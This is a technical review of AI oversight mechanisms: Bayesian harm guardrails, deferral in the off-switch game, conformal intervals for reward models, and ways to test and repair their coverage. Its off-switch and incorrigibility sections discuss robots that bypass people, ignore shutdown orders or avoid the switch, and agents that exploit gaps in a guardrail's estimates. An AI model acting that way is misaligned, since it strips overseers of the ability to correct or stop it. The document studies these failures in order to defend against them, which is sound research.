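False alarms can last a long time. Suppose a false theory starts with the same weight as the truth and gives an everyday event a 51% chance when the real chance is 50%. Once the truth dominates the posterior, the false theory is ruled out only when the probability it gives the observed data is 20 million times lower than the probability under the truth. That takes about 84,000 observations on average. A theory that agrees with the truth about everything observed, but wrongly predicts that an untried action would be disastrous, is never ruled out.

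The posterior must also be accurate at these tiny weights. If an approximation understates the true theory's weight by a factor of k, the limit on the failure probability rises from δ to kδ. With δ = 0.05, a factor of 20 raises the limit to 1, which removes the guarantee. Sampling does not easily solve this, because a theory at the cutoff would appear about once in 20 million draws.

### A test with exploding bandits

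Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a small game with ten actions. Each action has a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden rule determines which features add one unit of reward. The 1,024 possible rules have equal prior weight. The reward includes normally distributed noise with variance 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the episode ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects every action.

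Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it kept very few theories and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the average probability of harm under the posterior. Even a guardrail that used the true rule often failed to prevent an explosion when the allowed risk was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

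A 95% guarantee needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The explosion threshold is about 4.1 units of reward, so at the start, when every theory is still plausible, a limit of 10% allows only actions with at most two features. About 57% of episodes would have no such action and would end immediately. The theorem guarantees nothing once α is above 1/1,024, so it doesn't cover the intermediate settings that earned more reward.

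Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For large α, this happened much more often than the theorem required. But among actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. The safer actions had raised the overall figure. An overseer should therefore measure this kind of coverage separately for dangerous actions.

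Overcaution is the first of the paper's six open problems. The others are computing the posterior, finding the most alarming theory quickly, working with partial theories, turning written descriptions of harm into probabilities, and correcting for errors in learned estimates. Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent could learn to exploit those errors. This would be another case of the optimiser's curse, with the agent searching for actions whose risk the estimator understates.

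### When the true theory is missing

Without the true theory on the list, more data can make the guardrail confidently wrong. Suppose it has two theories with equal prior weight.

| | Chance of an everyday event | Chance that a new action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, not on the list | 50% | 90% |
| Theory A | 52% | 90% |
| Theory B | 51% | 1% |

The guardrail has many observations of the everyday event, but nobody has tried the new action. Theory B predicts the everyday event slightly better, so it gains weight. After about 28,000 observations, theory A typically falls below the cutoff of 5 in 100 million, and the guardrail's upper bound on the chance of harm drops from 90% to 1%. After 100,000 observations, theory A's weight is about 10⁻²⁶.

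This follows from the misspecified limit theorem, which says that the posterior settles on the theory closest to the truth in relative entropy. Bengio and colleagues point out that their convergence result for independent data still holds in this form. The harm bound does not, because relative entropy compares predictions of the observations, and theory B is wrong about something unobserved.

They also give an example in which the posterior never settles. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and only two theories are considered, which we can take to be that heads comes up 70% of the time and that it comes up 30% of the time. Both are equally wrong, and the posterior swings between them forever. After 10,000 tosses, there is about an 85% chance that one of them has a posterior probability below 5 in 100 million.

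Faulty records of harm create a related problem. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the records show harm. As long as the records are right, the theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If someone tampers with the records, the theory about real harm starts to predict them badly and loses weight. Bengio and colleagues see a partial solution in making α small enough that the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can try to block the first instance.

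### Pessimistic agents and sets of distributions

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent around similar reasoning in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined weight to exceed a number β. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over those models. This resembles pessimistic offline learning, but the agent continues to act and learn.

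The models it keeps form a credible set, so the result above shows how large β has to be. The set has coverage of at least 1 − δ if the total weight left out is below δw₀(i\*). For a prior weight of one in a million, guaranteeing 95% coverage this way (δ = 0.05) requires a 99.999995% credible set, or β of at least 0.99999995.

An agent this cautious might never act, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, which is either a person or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent very probably won't cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. They also prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of handing over control falls to zero. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a possible answer to overcaution in their own guardrail. A mentor is the most convincing answer available, since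 demonstrations of safe behaviour can eliminate false alarms that passive data never would, but the agent's model class still has to contain the truth.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes that requirement. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set. The truth only has to lie inside one of the sets, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

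In the example with theories A and B, each theory could allow any chance between 45% and 55% for the everyday event while keeping its own figure for harm. Both sets would then contain the right chance for the everyday event, and no number of observations of it would favour theory B. A guardrail that used the higher harm figure would continue to report 90%, but it would also do so if the new action were harmless, until someone collected data about the action itself. The overseer also has to choose how wide to make the sets, because sets that are too narrow would again exclude the truth, while very wide ones would nearly always make the worst case a disaster.

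### LawZero's later design

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with guardrails for other AI systems, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Be Giant. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal safety case.

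The design's central network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing that 55% figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

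This guardrail uses one averaged probability, like the simpler guardrail in the bandit experiment, and does not search for the most alarming plausible theory. Suppose that an answer is certain to cause harm under theories with a combined weight of 1%, and makes no difference to the risk under the rest. Releasing the answer then raises the log-odds of harm by 2.4 if the background risk is 0.1%, but by only 0.1 if the background risk is 10%. A threshold of 1 would block the answer in the first case but not the second, whereas the 2024 guardrail would report a 100% chance of harm in both.

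The main theorem of the safety case concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. It bounds the probability of this by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Nobody can compute either number directly. The paper illustrates the scale with a harmful plan that needs 10,000 misjudgements, each with a 1% chance. If they were independent, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

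The paper states that the theorem does not assume independence, and the figure should provide little reassurance. A Predictor that misclassified one style of conversation as harmless could make all 10,000 misjudgements at once, just as the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake.

The safety case measures harm by the posterior instead of the truth, which is the important point for coverage. It assumes that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe enough, with the caveat that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. It also leaves adversarial queries to future work. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a director of the organisation calls the system "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". That claim goes well beyond the theorems, because an agent trained to get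 its actions past the guardrail would produce the adversarial queries that the safety case leaves out.

### When is it worth asking?

A system that defers needs to know when a person's answer is worth the trouble. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action has utility U for the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. Switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the value of asking is

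$$E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0).$$

In the off-switch game, a robot's expected gain from deferring to a rational human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the utility of its proposed action, U, could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about its objective gives a robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

The size of that reason depends on the error bar. If the robot's belief is normal with a positive mean μ and standard deviation s, the value of asking is

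$$s\,\varphi(\mu/s) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/s),$$

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The table uses a mean of 1.

| Believed standard deviation | Believed chance that the action is harmful | Value of asking | Asks at a cost of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 7.7% | 0.024 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.00003 | No |

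If the right standard deviation is 1 and the robot uses 0.3, it underestimates the value of asking by a factor of about 2,500. It never asks, although the benefit of asking would be eight times the penalty, and 16% of its actions do harm. A smaller error can cause the same problem, because the robot stops asking once the standard deviation it uses falls below about 0.58.

An overconfident robot may avoid asking a person even when there is no penalty for asking. If the person gives the wrong answer 1% of the time at random, asking is still worth 0.07 to a robot whose posterior has a standard deviation of 1. It is worth −0.01 to a robot whose posterior has a standard deviation of 0.3, because that robot expects the person to stop good actions far more often than bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise find that a confident robot may bypass an unreliable person. They think this is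 right for a driverless car with a toddler on board, but an overconfident robot could bypass a competent adult in the same way.

Their model rules out overconfidence by assuming that the robot's initial belief matches the distribution from which U is drawn. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly has "Nature" choose the utility according to a given probability distribution. In both models, the conclusion that the robot will defer depends on its belief being right.

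### Beliefs that leave no room for correction

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied how wrong beliefs affect a robot that learns what a person values from the person's orders and may override an order it takes for a mistake. They found that the robot is less obedient than it should be when its model lacks some of the features the person cares about, and that irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model, much as a slightly too rough prior is safer than a smooth one.

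Suppose a car is going too fast in snow and its owner tells it to slow down. The car's model has no feature for snow, and past orders have left it with odds of a million to one that driving fast is better. If the model sets the chance of a wrong order at 1%, the new order reduces those odds only to about 10,000 to one, so the car keeps driving fast.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. In their model, a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should nearly always obey the first order, so early disobedience suggests that features are missing.

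*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a related proposal in which the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts them accurately. Carey objects that a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction when it has the others. The objection is sound, because a self-driving car could predict every order correctly during a summer trial and still fail in the snow.

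Carey's main example shows that a robot can be uncertain and still ignore every order. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. Its belief about θ is correct, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In the 5% of cases where the error occurs and θ is 1, the result is −50. The average result across all cases is therefore negative whatever the person does, because even a result of 2 in the other 95% would raise it only to −0.6.

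An order to shut down doesn't change what the robot does, because it still expects more from continuing. If the engineers wire the switch so that the robot always obeys it, the person can get an average of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expected to gain by continuing leaves it indifferent, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

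The robot's posterior fails on coverage because it gives the true reward function no weight. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is unrealistic, and recommends shutdown methods that depend on one small verified component instead of a whole prior. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, makes the narrower point that a system may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. Carey's conclusion seems the better guide for an overseer, because a shutdown mechanism is most needed when the specification has already failed.

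Watching people sometimes cannot provide certainty about their goals, even when the model is right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a person who has one of two goals and takes an action that is best for both. If k actions tie for best under the true goal and m under the other, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of the true goal by m/k. When k equals m, the odds stay the same however often the person repeats the choice, so a system that becomes nearly certain from such observations is making a mistake.

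### Testing a guardrail or a deferral rule

An overseer can test a guardrail by removing one theory from its list, simulating data from that theory, and comparing the reported upper bound with the true chance of harm as the data grow. If the missing theory matters, the bound will fall below the true value and stay there. In real use, the overseer should compare the leading theory's predictions with the raw data, since a theory can fit better than its rivals and still fit badly. In the example with theories A and B, theory B's predictions are already more than three standard errors from the data when theory A drops out, and about six after 100,000 observations. If every remaining theory fails such a test, the overseer can no longer trust the bound on harm.

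To test a deferral rule, the overseer can have people judge a random sample of the actions the system took without consulting a person, and compare the share that were harmful with the share the system predicted. For the robot with an assumed standard deviation of 0.3, the predicted share was 0.04% but the real share was 16%, and a sample of 20 would contain at least one harmful action 97% of the time. The overseer can also give the system simulated objections to check whether any of them change its decision. If none do, as in Carey's example, consulting a person will not make the system safer.

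## Measuring coverage and repairing it

Every check so far comes down to counting how often an interval misses a value that the tester knows. An audit of a complete oversight scheme has five steps:

1. Name the target. It could be one answer's reward, the difference between two answers or the next rater's label. If raters disagree, the overseer also has to decide whose preferences the reward should represent.
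2. Declare the class of truths. It should include rewards that the prior makes unlikely, rewards that change sharply after small edits, and populations of raters who disagree.
3. Choose a source of truth, which can be a simulated reward, repeated human labels or later outcomes.
4. Decide whether to retrain the model on fresh datasets or to keep one trained model and vary only the test cases.
5. Count the misses overall, within each important subgroup, and on outputs that an optimiser chose. Note on which side of the interval each true value fell.

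A simulated reward is easy to produce and known exactly, but testing against it only catches failures that somebody thought to simulate. Repeated labels capture real preferences, along with any bias the raters share. Later outcomes, such as whether a program worked or a patient recovered, don't depend on raters' tastes, but they arrive late and can't be observed for actions that the system blocked. Simulation is a sensible first test because an interval that fails there isn't worth the extra effort of testing against labels or outcomes.

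With 200 independent trials and true coverage of 95%, the observed coverage has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 200} \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. The overseer should expect about ten misses, and any result between 92% and 98% would be unremarkable. Small subgroups are much harder to judge. In a subgroup of 20 trials, an interval whose real coverage is only 90% would miss at most once 39% of the time.

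Trials that share a trained model are rarely independent, because one unlucky dataset affects all of them. Suppose any two misses by the same model have a correlation of 0.1. Testing one model on 200 cases then provides about as much information about the training method as 10 independent trials, and the standard error of the coverage estimate is 7 percentage points. Training 20 models on separate datasets and testing each on ten cases reduces the standard error to 2.1 points with the same number of cases. An overseer who only wants to know how one finished model performs on a fixed population can skip the retraining.

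### Checking the computation with simulated data

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard test of posterior software. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, draws L samples from the computed posterior, and counts how many are below the true value. This count is the true value's rank. If the computation is right, the true value and the posterior samples come from the same distribution given the data, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely.

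After many repetitions, a histogram of the ranks should be flat. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. Correlated samples from a Markov chain can also pile ranks up at the ends, so the tester should thin the chain first.

The tester can rank any single number computed from the parameters, and the result can depend on which number they choose. In the two-weight example, the mean-field approximation would produce a hump for the output on the familiar input and a U for the output on the unusual one. A tester who ranked only the familiar output would conclude that the approximation was too cautious.

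This test cannot detect a wrong model, because it uses the same prior and likelihood to generate the data and to analyse them. In the one-mean example, the exact posterior gives a flat histogram, yet its coverage is 41% when the true mean is 3. The histogram is also flat for a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the real variance is 4, although the model's intervals have 67% coverage on real data. Talts and colleagues describe the calibration as "limited exclusively to the computational aspect".

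The ranks test the model when the data come from a source other than that model. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) suggests simulating data from one model, fitting other models to them, and comparing how far each one's rank histogram departs from flat. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025), posteriors learned only from simulations failed a rank check on 1,000 held-out calibration pairs in a simple Gaussian task. In a wind-tunnel task, every method had uneven ranks even after correction with 1,000 calibration pairs.

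Delaunoy (*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, 2024) finds that posteriors learned by neural networks can be overconfident, and adds a training penalty called balancing that favours wider posteriors. Delaunoy argues that scientists should prefer overestimating uncertainty, because failing to rule out a false theory is less harmful than ruling out a true one, which can happen when an interval is too narrow.

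### Simulating from several plausible processes

A tester who doesn't trust the prior can use the data to choose which populations to simulate. Andrews, Essig Aberg and Shapiro (2026) automate this in *A Bayesian Critic for Frequentist Procedures*. Their "critic" gives each record in the dataset a random positive weight and scales the weights to add up to one. It treats the weighted dataset as one plausible version of the whole population, for which the true value of the target is known. It then draws many new datasets from this population, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals miss the true value. Repeating this with new weights gives a range of plausible coverages.

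They first tried this on a voting experiment with 16,181 people, in which a phone call raised turnout by 4.77 percentage points. Using 200 weighted populations and 500 datasets from each, the critic found no sign that the usual 95% interval for this effect had coverage below 90%. For the cost per extra vote, which is calculated by dividing by the effect, it gave a 1% probability that coverage was that low and a 28% probability that the bias exceeded 5% of the estimate.

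Andrews and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the interval has its stated coverage for every process near the true one, the critic's doubts fade away as the sample grows. The critic's approval is weaker evidence than its doubt, because someone with different beliefs about the population could still have reason to doubt the interval.

The method is useful for small reward models, but refitting a large network 100,000 times is infeasible. It also requires independent records. With the 500 raters who each judged 20 pairs, the analyst has to weight whole raters to find that coverage of the fitted difference is about 50%, because weighting single comparisons would suggest 95%.

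Two other limits matter more for oversight. First, the target must be determined by the distribution of the data, so pooled comparisons of A with B cannot show that an interval around 0.104 misses the raters' average of −0.2. Second, the simulated datasets contain only records already observed, so a kind of deceptive answer that is absent from the data will be absent from every simulation.

### Reshaping a posterior

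Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, go beyond testing and repair the intervals. Their Frequentist-Bayes method needs calibration pairs, each consisting of a known true value and the data it produced. It treats the posterior density at θ as a score for how plausible θ is. From the calibration pairs, it learns the score's lower cutoff c(θ), which the score falls below in only 5% of datasets when θ is true. The repaired set is

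$$B(x) = \{\theta : \hat\pi(\theta \mid x) > c(\theta)\}.$$

A credible set uses one cutoff for all values of θ, but this cutoff varies with θ and is low where the prior would otherwise cause misses. With enough calibration data, coverage is 95% at every θ by construction. The next table applies the exact cutoff to the one-mean example.

| Observation | Credible interval | Repaired interval | Ordinary interval |
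|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 to 1.39 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 2.89 | 0.43 to 4.64 | 1.04 to 4.96 |
| 6 | 1.61 to 4.39 | 1.45 to 7.64 | 4.04 to 7.96 |

The repaired interval is shorter than the ordinary one when the observation agrees with the prior, but becomes much longer when they conflict. Carzon and colleagues prove that if the prior matches the true values, no other valid method gives smaller sets on average.

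In one test, a network trained on simulated gamma rays from the Crab Nebula estimated the energy and direction of new rays. Its 90% credible sets had 86% coverage for the Crab Nebula, 81% for a different known source and 73% for a hypothetical dark matter signal, which produces more of the high-energy rays that were rare in training. Reshaping brought coverage to about 90% for each. In another test, a network trained mostly on giant stars had almost no coverage for stars like the Sun. Coverage improved when the method used data from a follow-up survey, which was simulated by holding back part of the original data.

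The method remains valid if the true values become more or less common, but not if a given true value starts to produce different data. Gamma rays meet this condition because those of the same energy and direction obey the same physics whatever their source. Optimising a language model, however, changes the answers it writes at a given true reward. Before optimisation, answers with a true reward of −2 may usually get low scores from the reward model. Afterwards, the policy mostly writes answers of that quality that get high scores, so the old cutoffs no longer apply. Outside simulations, overseers also seldom have calibration pairs with known true rewards.

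### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the need to know the true reward by covering something observable instead, such as the rating a person will give to an answer. Suppose a trainer has a fitted model and 500 rated answers that played no part in training. The trainer computes a score for each, here the absolute difference between the predicted and actual rating, and sorts the scores. For a miss rate of 5%, the cutoff is the score in position

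$$\lceil 0.95 \times (500+1) \rceil = \lceil 475.95 \rceil = 476,$$

counting from the smallest. The interval for a new rating is the prediction plus or minus this cutoff.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 500 calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the sorted list of all the scores. The interval contains the new rating exactly when the new score is no larger than the 476th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the first 476 positions. This has probability 476/501, or 95.01%, and ties can only raise it.

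This argument doesn't require a correct prior, likelihood or approximation. A bad model produces large scores and wide intervals. The trainer can also divide each error by an ensemble's reported spread before sorting. The cutoff then multiplies that spread, so the intervals remain wider where the members disagree. For a lower bound, the score should be the prediction minus the rating, so that only overestimates count.

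The 95% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. With 500 calibration cases, coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases and a finite 99.9% interval needs at least 999, so a small sample is not enough for the method to certify that failures are very rare.

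An interval that covers ratings may not cover the reward behind them. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, an interval for the median rating at a given input is as hard to obtain as one for the next rating. The median contains no noise, but without such assumptions this does not guarantee a much shorter interval.

### Coverage for each input

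Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over inputs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals never contain the true value for patients under 25 but contain it more than 95% of the time for older patients. Conditional coverage would require 95% coverage for every kind of patient or, for a reward model, for every answer.

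No method can guarantee conditional coverage, meaning coverage at each particular input, for every distribution and still give useful intervals. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration data will almost never contain the exact input in question, and without assumptions the outcome there could be anything. Barber and colleagues restate the theorem that any method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every such input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews related impossibility results for conditional means and medians.

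Asking for 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases also requires considerably wider intervals. An ordinary 99.5% interval achieves it, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members (0.5/10). Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. An overseer who names a few subgroups in advance can avoid much of this widening by calibrating each one separately.

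Selection breaks exchangeability too, but calibrating on selected answers can restore it. In the earlier example with 100 equally good candidates, suppose the trainer collects 500 winners whose true rewards are known and calibrates a 97.5% lower bound on them. The cutoff will be near 3.48 standard errors, the correct value, even if the trainer doesn't know that the errors are normal. If the trainer then searches among 1,000 candidates without recalibrating, the true reward will fall below the bound 22% of the time.

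For a trained policy, the equivalent is to freeze it, collect judgements of its answers, and recalibrate after each round of training. It takes less work to reweight old answers by how much more likely the new policy makes them, but this soon becomes impractical. If the new policy makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5% more likely, that answer's weight is about 17,000.

### UARM

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conformal reward model called UARM. It predicts quantiles for the rating of each answer and joins neighbouring quantile ranges into an interval, using held-out ratings to determine how many to join. The method is meant for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how far each reward is above or below the group's average. UARM reduces the influence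 of answers with wide intervals.

The paper's claim of conditional coverage rests on a theorem that holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data. The theorem also assumes most of what an overseer would want to check, namely that the learned quantiles converge to the true distribution of ratings for nearly every answer.

The theorem behind the marginal guarantee assumes exchangeability, but its proof also requires each interval to contain the next smaller one. This can fail if ratings cluster around two values, as they could when raters form two camps, because the shortest interval may be near one cluster and the next shortest near the other.

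Pan and colleagues measured prediction accuracy on the half of the test answers with the lowest reported uncertainty, and UARM did best on all three datasets. On HelpSteer, its predictions explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings, against 52.7% for the next-best methods. They did not report coverage, and these results can't substitute for it because they would be the same if every interval were ten times shorter.

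The reweighting step also has problems. It treats an interval's full width as the half-width when converting it to a standard deviation, which makes the noise variance four times too large for normal errors. In the paper's example, a good answer scores 8 and a padded one wrongly scores 20, so the group's average is 9 and GRPO penalises the good answer. UARM weakens the padded answer's reward but keeps the average of 9 as the baseline, so it still penalises the good answer.

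Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but all their experiments are offline and train no policy. The calibration ratings come from the same distribution as the training data, and they acknowledge that severe distribution shifts during policy training may affect reliability. The coverage theorem no longer applies once the policy's answers differ in distribution from the calibration answers.

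### LatentCP-DPO

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) targets the hidden reward difference instead of a rating. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It first makes a conformal set of labels for each comparison, and this set can contain A, B or both. It then keeps every reward difference that would give the labels in that set a high enough probability.

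Suppose the label sets miss 10% of labels on average, and the method keeps a reward difference in its interval if that difference implies at most a one-in-three chance of a label outside the set. When the interval excludes the true difference, the label set has more than a one-in-three chance of missing the label. This can happen for at most 30% of pairs, because otherwise the average miss rate would exceed 10%. The intervals therefore have at least 70% marginal coverage of the true difference, provided that the Bradley-Terry model is right and the new pair is exchangeable with the calibration pairs.

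In this case, a label set containing only A gives an interval from 0.69 upwards in A's favour, while a set containing both labels gives the whole number line. On human comparisons from HelpSteer2, 90% label sets had 89% coverage and contained 1.66 labels on average, so about two thirds of pairs got both labels. An interval covering the whole number line can't miss, so all the misses that the guarantee allows could fall on the remaining third, and about nine in ten of these informative intervals could be wrong. Misses are especially likely when two answers are nearly equal in quality, because every single-label interval excludes small differences.

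Coverage was much better than this in a simulation with real prompts, known rewards and rankings of six answers. The sets contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time, compared with a guarantee of 70%, and coverage stayed near 98% after mild changes to how the simulated raters chose. The changes did not include raters with opposing preferences. The theorem allows for a wrong model, but the guarantee is then weaker. If the model's preference probabilities are wrong by 5 percentage points on average, guaranteed coverage falls from 70% to 55%.

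The policy trains on the worst case within these sets. With 20% of the HelpSteer2 labels flipped, ordinary DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, while LatentCP-DPO stayed near 57.4%. The paper also proves that training this cautiously can leave a bias that more unlabelled data will not remove.

These are good reasons to try the method on noisy labels, but the coverage guarantee covers only pairs like those in the calibration set, not new answers from the finished policy. A separate bound on the policy's performance assumes that the collected comparisons limit the errors on such answers. The paper leaves online training to future work.

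### The conformal Bayesian bootstrap

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) also gives data points random weights, but estimates their effect on predictions without refitting the model. A concentration setting controls how unequal the weights are and therefore how much the predictions spread. Gibson tunes this setting on held-out data, usually to maximize average log-probability. Despite its name, the method does not provide the finite-sample coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction.

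The results are mixed. Across ten simulated functions, the method's 90% intervals had average coverage of 86%. The paper's table gives the same figure for a Bayesian neural network, but its text gives about 55%. On Californian house prices, the method's 95% intervals had 89.1% coverage, compared with 94.7% for Monte Carlo dropout. Gibson warns that the approximation can fail for networks with many more weights than data points. The paper does not test reward models. Reweighting old data also cannot represent new kinds of answer that a policy learns to write.

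### Matching failures to repairs

The repairs in the next table are the best available, but several only reduce the problem.

| Failure | Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior too narrow or badly centred | Misses fall on the side nearer the prior's centre | Simulate true values far from the centre | Widen the prior, or reshape the posterior with known true values |
| Prior too smooth | Error shrinks more slowly than the interval; misses cluster at sharp features | Refit at several sample sizes, using rough true functions | Undersmooth slightly |
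| Tuning misses fine detail | Tuned smoothness suddenly drops as data grow | Repeat the tuning on simulated rewards with sharp local changes | Inflate the interval, measure error on separate data, and collect pairs with small edits |
| Likelihood gives the wrong width | Refits on resampled raters vary more than the posterior implies | Resample whole raters | Sandwich correction by rater; tempering if one factor fits all directions |
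| Likelihood gives the wrong target | Estimates depend on which pairs raters compared, or all raters share a bias | Predict unseen kinds of pair; compare with an independent measurement | Change the rater model or collect different data |
| Approximation loses correlations | Too wide on familiar inputs, too narrow on unusual ones | Rank checks on both kinds of prediction | Sample for longer or keep the correlations |
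| Ensemble shares a bias | Members agree but miss in the same direction | Train on simulated data from a different kind of model | Vary the pretraining, then calibrate on held-out truth |
| Arbitrary reward constant | Single rewards vary but differences agree | Compare the two spreads | Use intervals for differences |
| Errors cancel in averages | Good overall calibration, poor subgroups | Collect many labels per pair in each subgroup | Calibrate subgroups separately |
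| Optimiser selects errors | Misses increase with search strength | Judge the best of 1, 16, 64 and 256 answers | Recalibrate on selected answers and limit the search |
| Offline penalty too small | Real return is below the pessimistic value | Run a supervised trial or hide part of the log | Use independent value targets and a larger penalty |
| True theory missing from a guardrail | The harm bound falls below the real risk | Remove a theory and simulate from it | Broaden the theories and defer to people when all fit badly |
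| System too confident to ask | Unreviewed actions do more harm than predicted | Review a random sample of them | Widen the uncertainty and keep a separate, verified shutdown |
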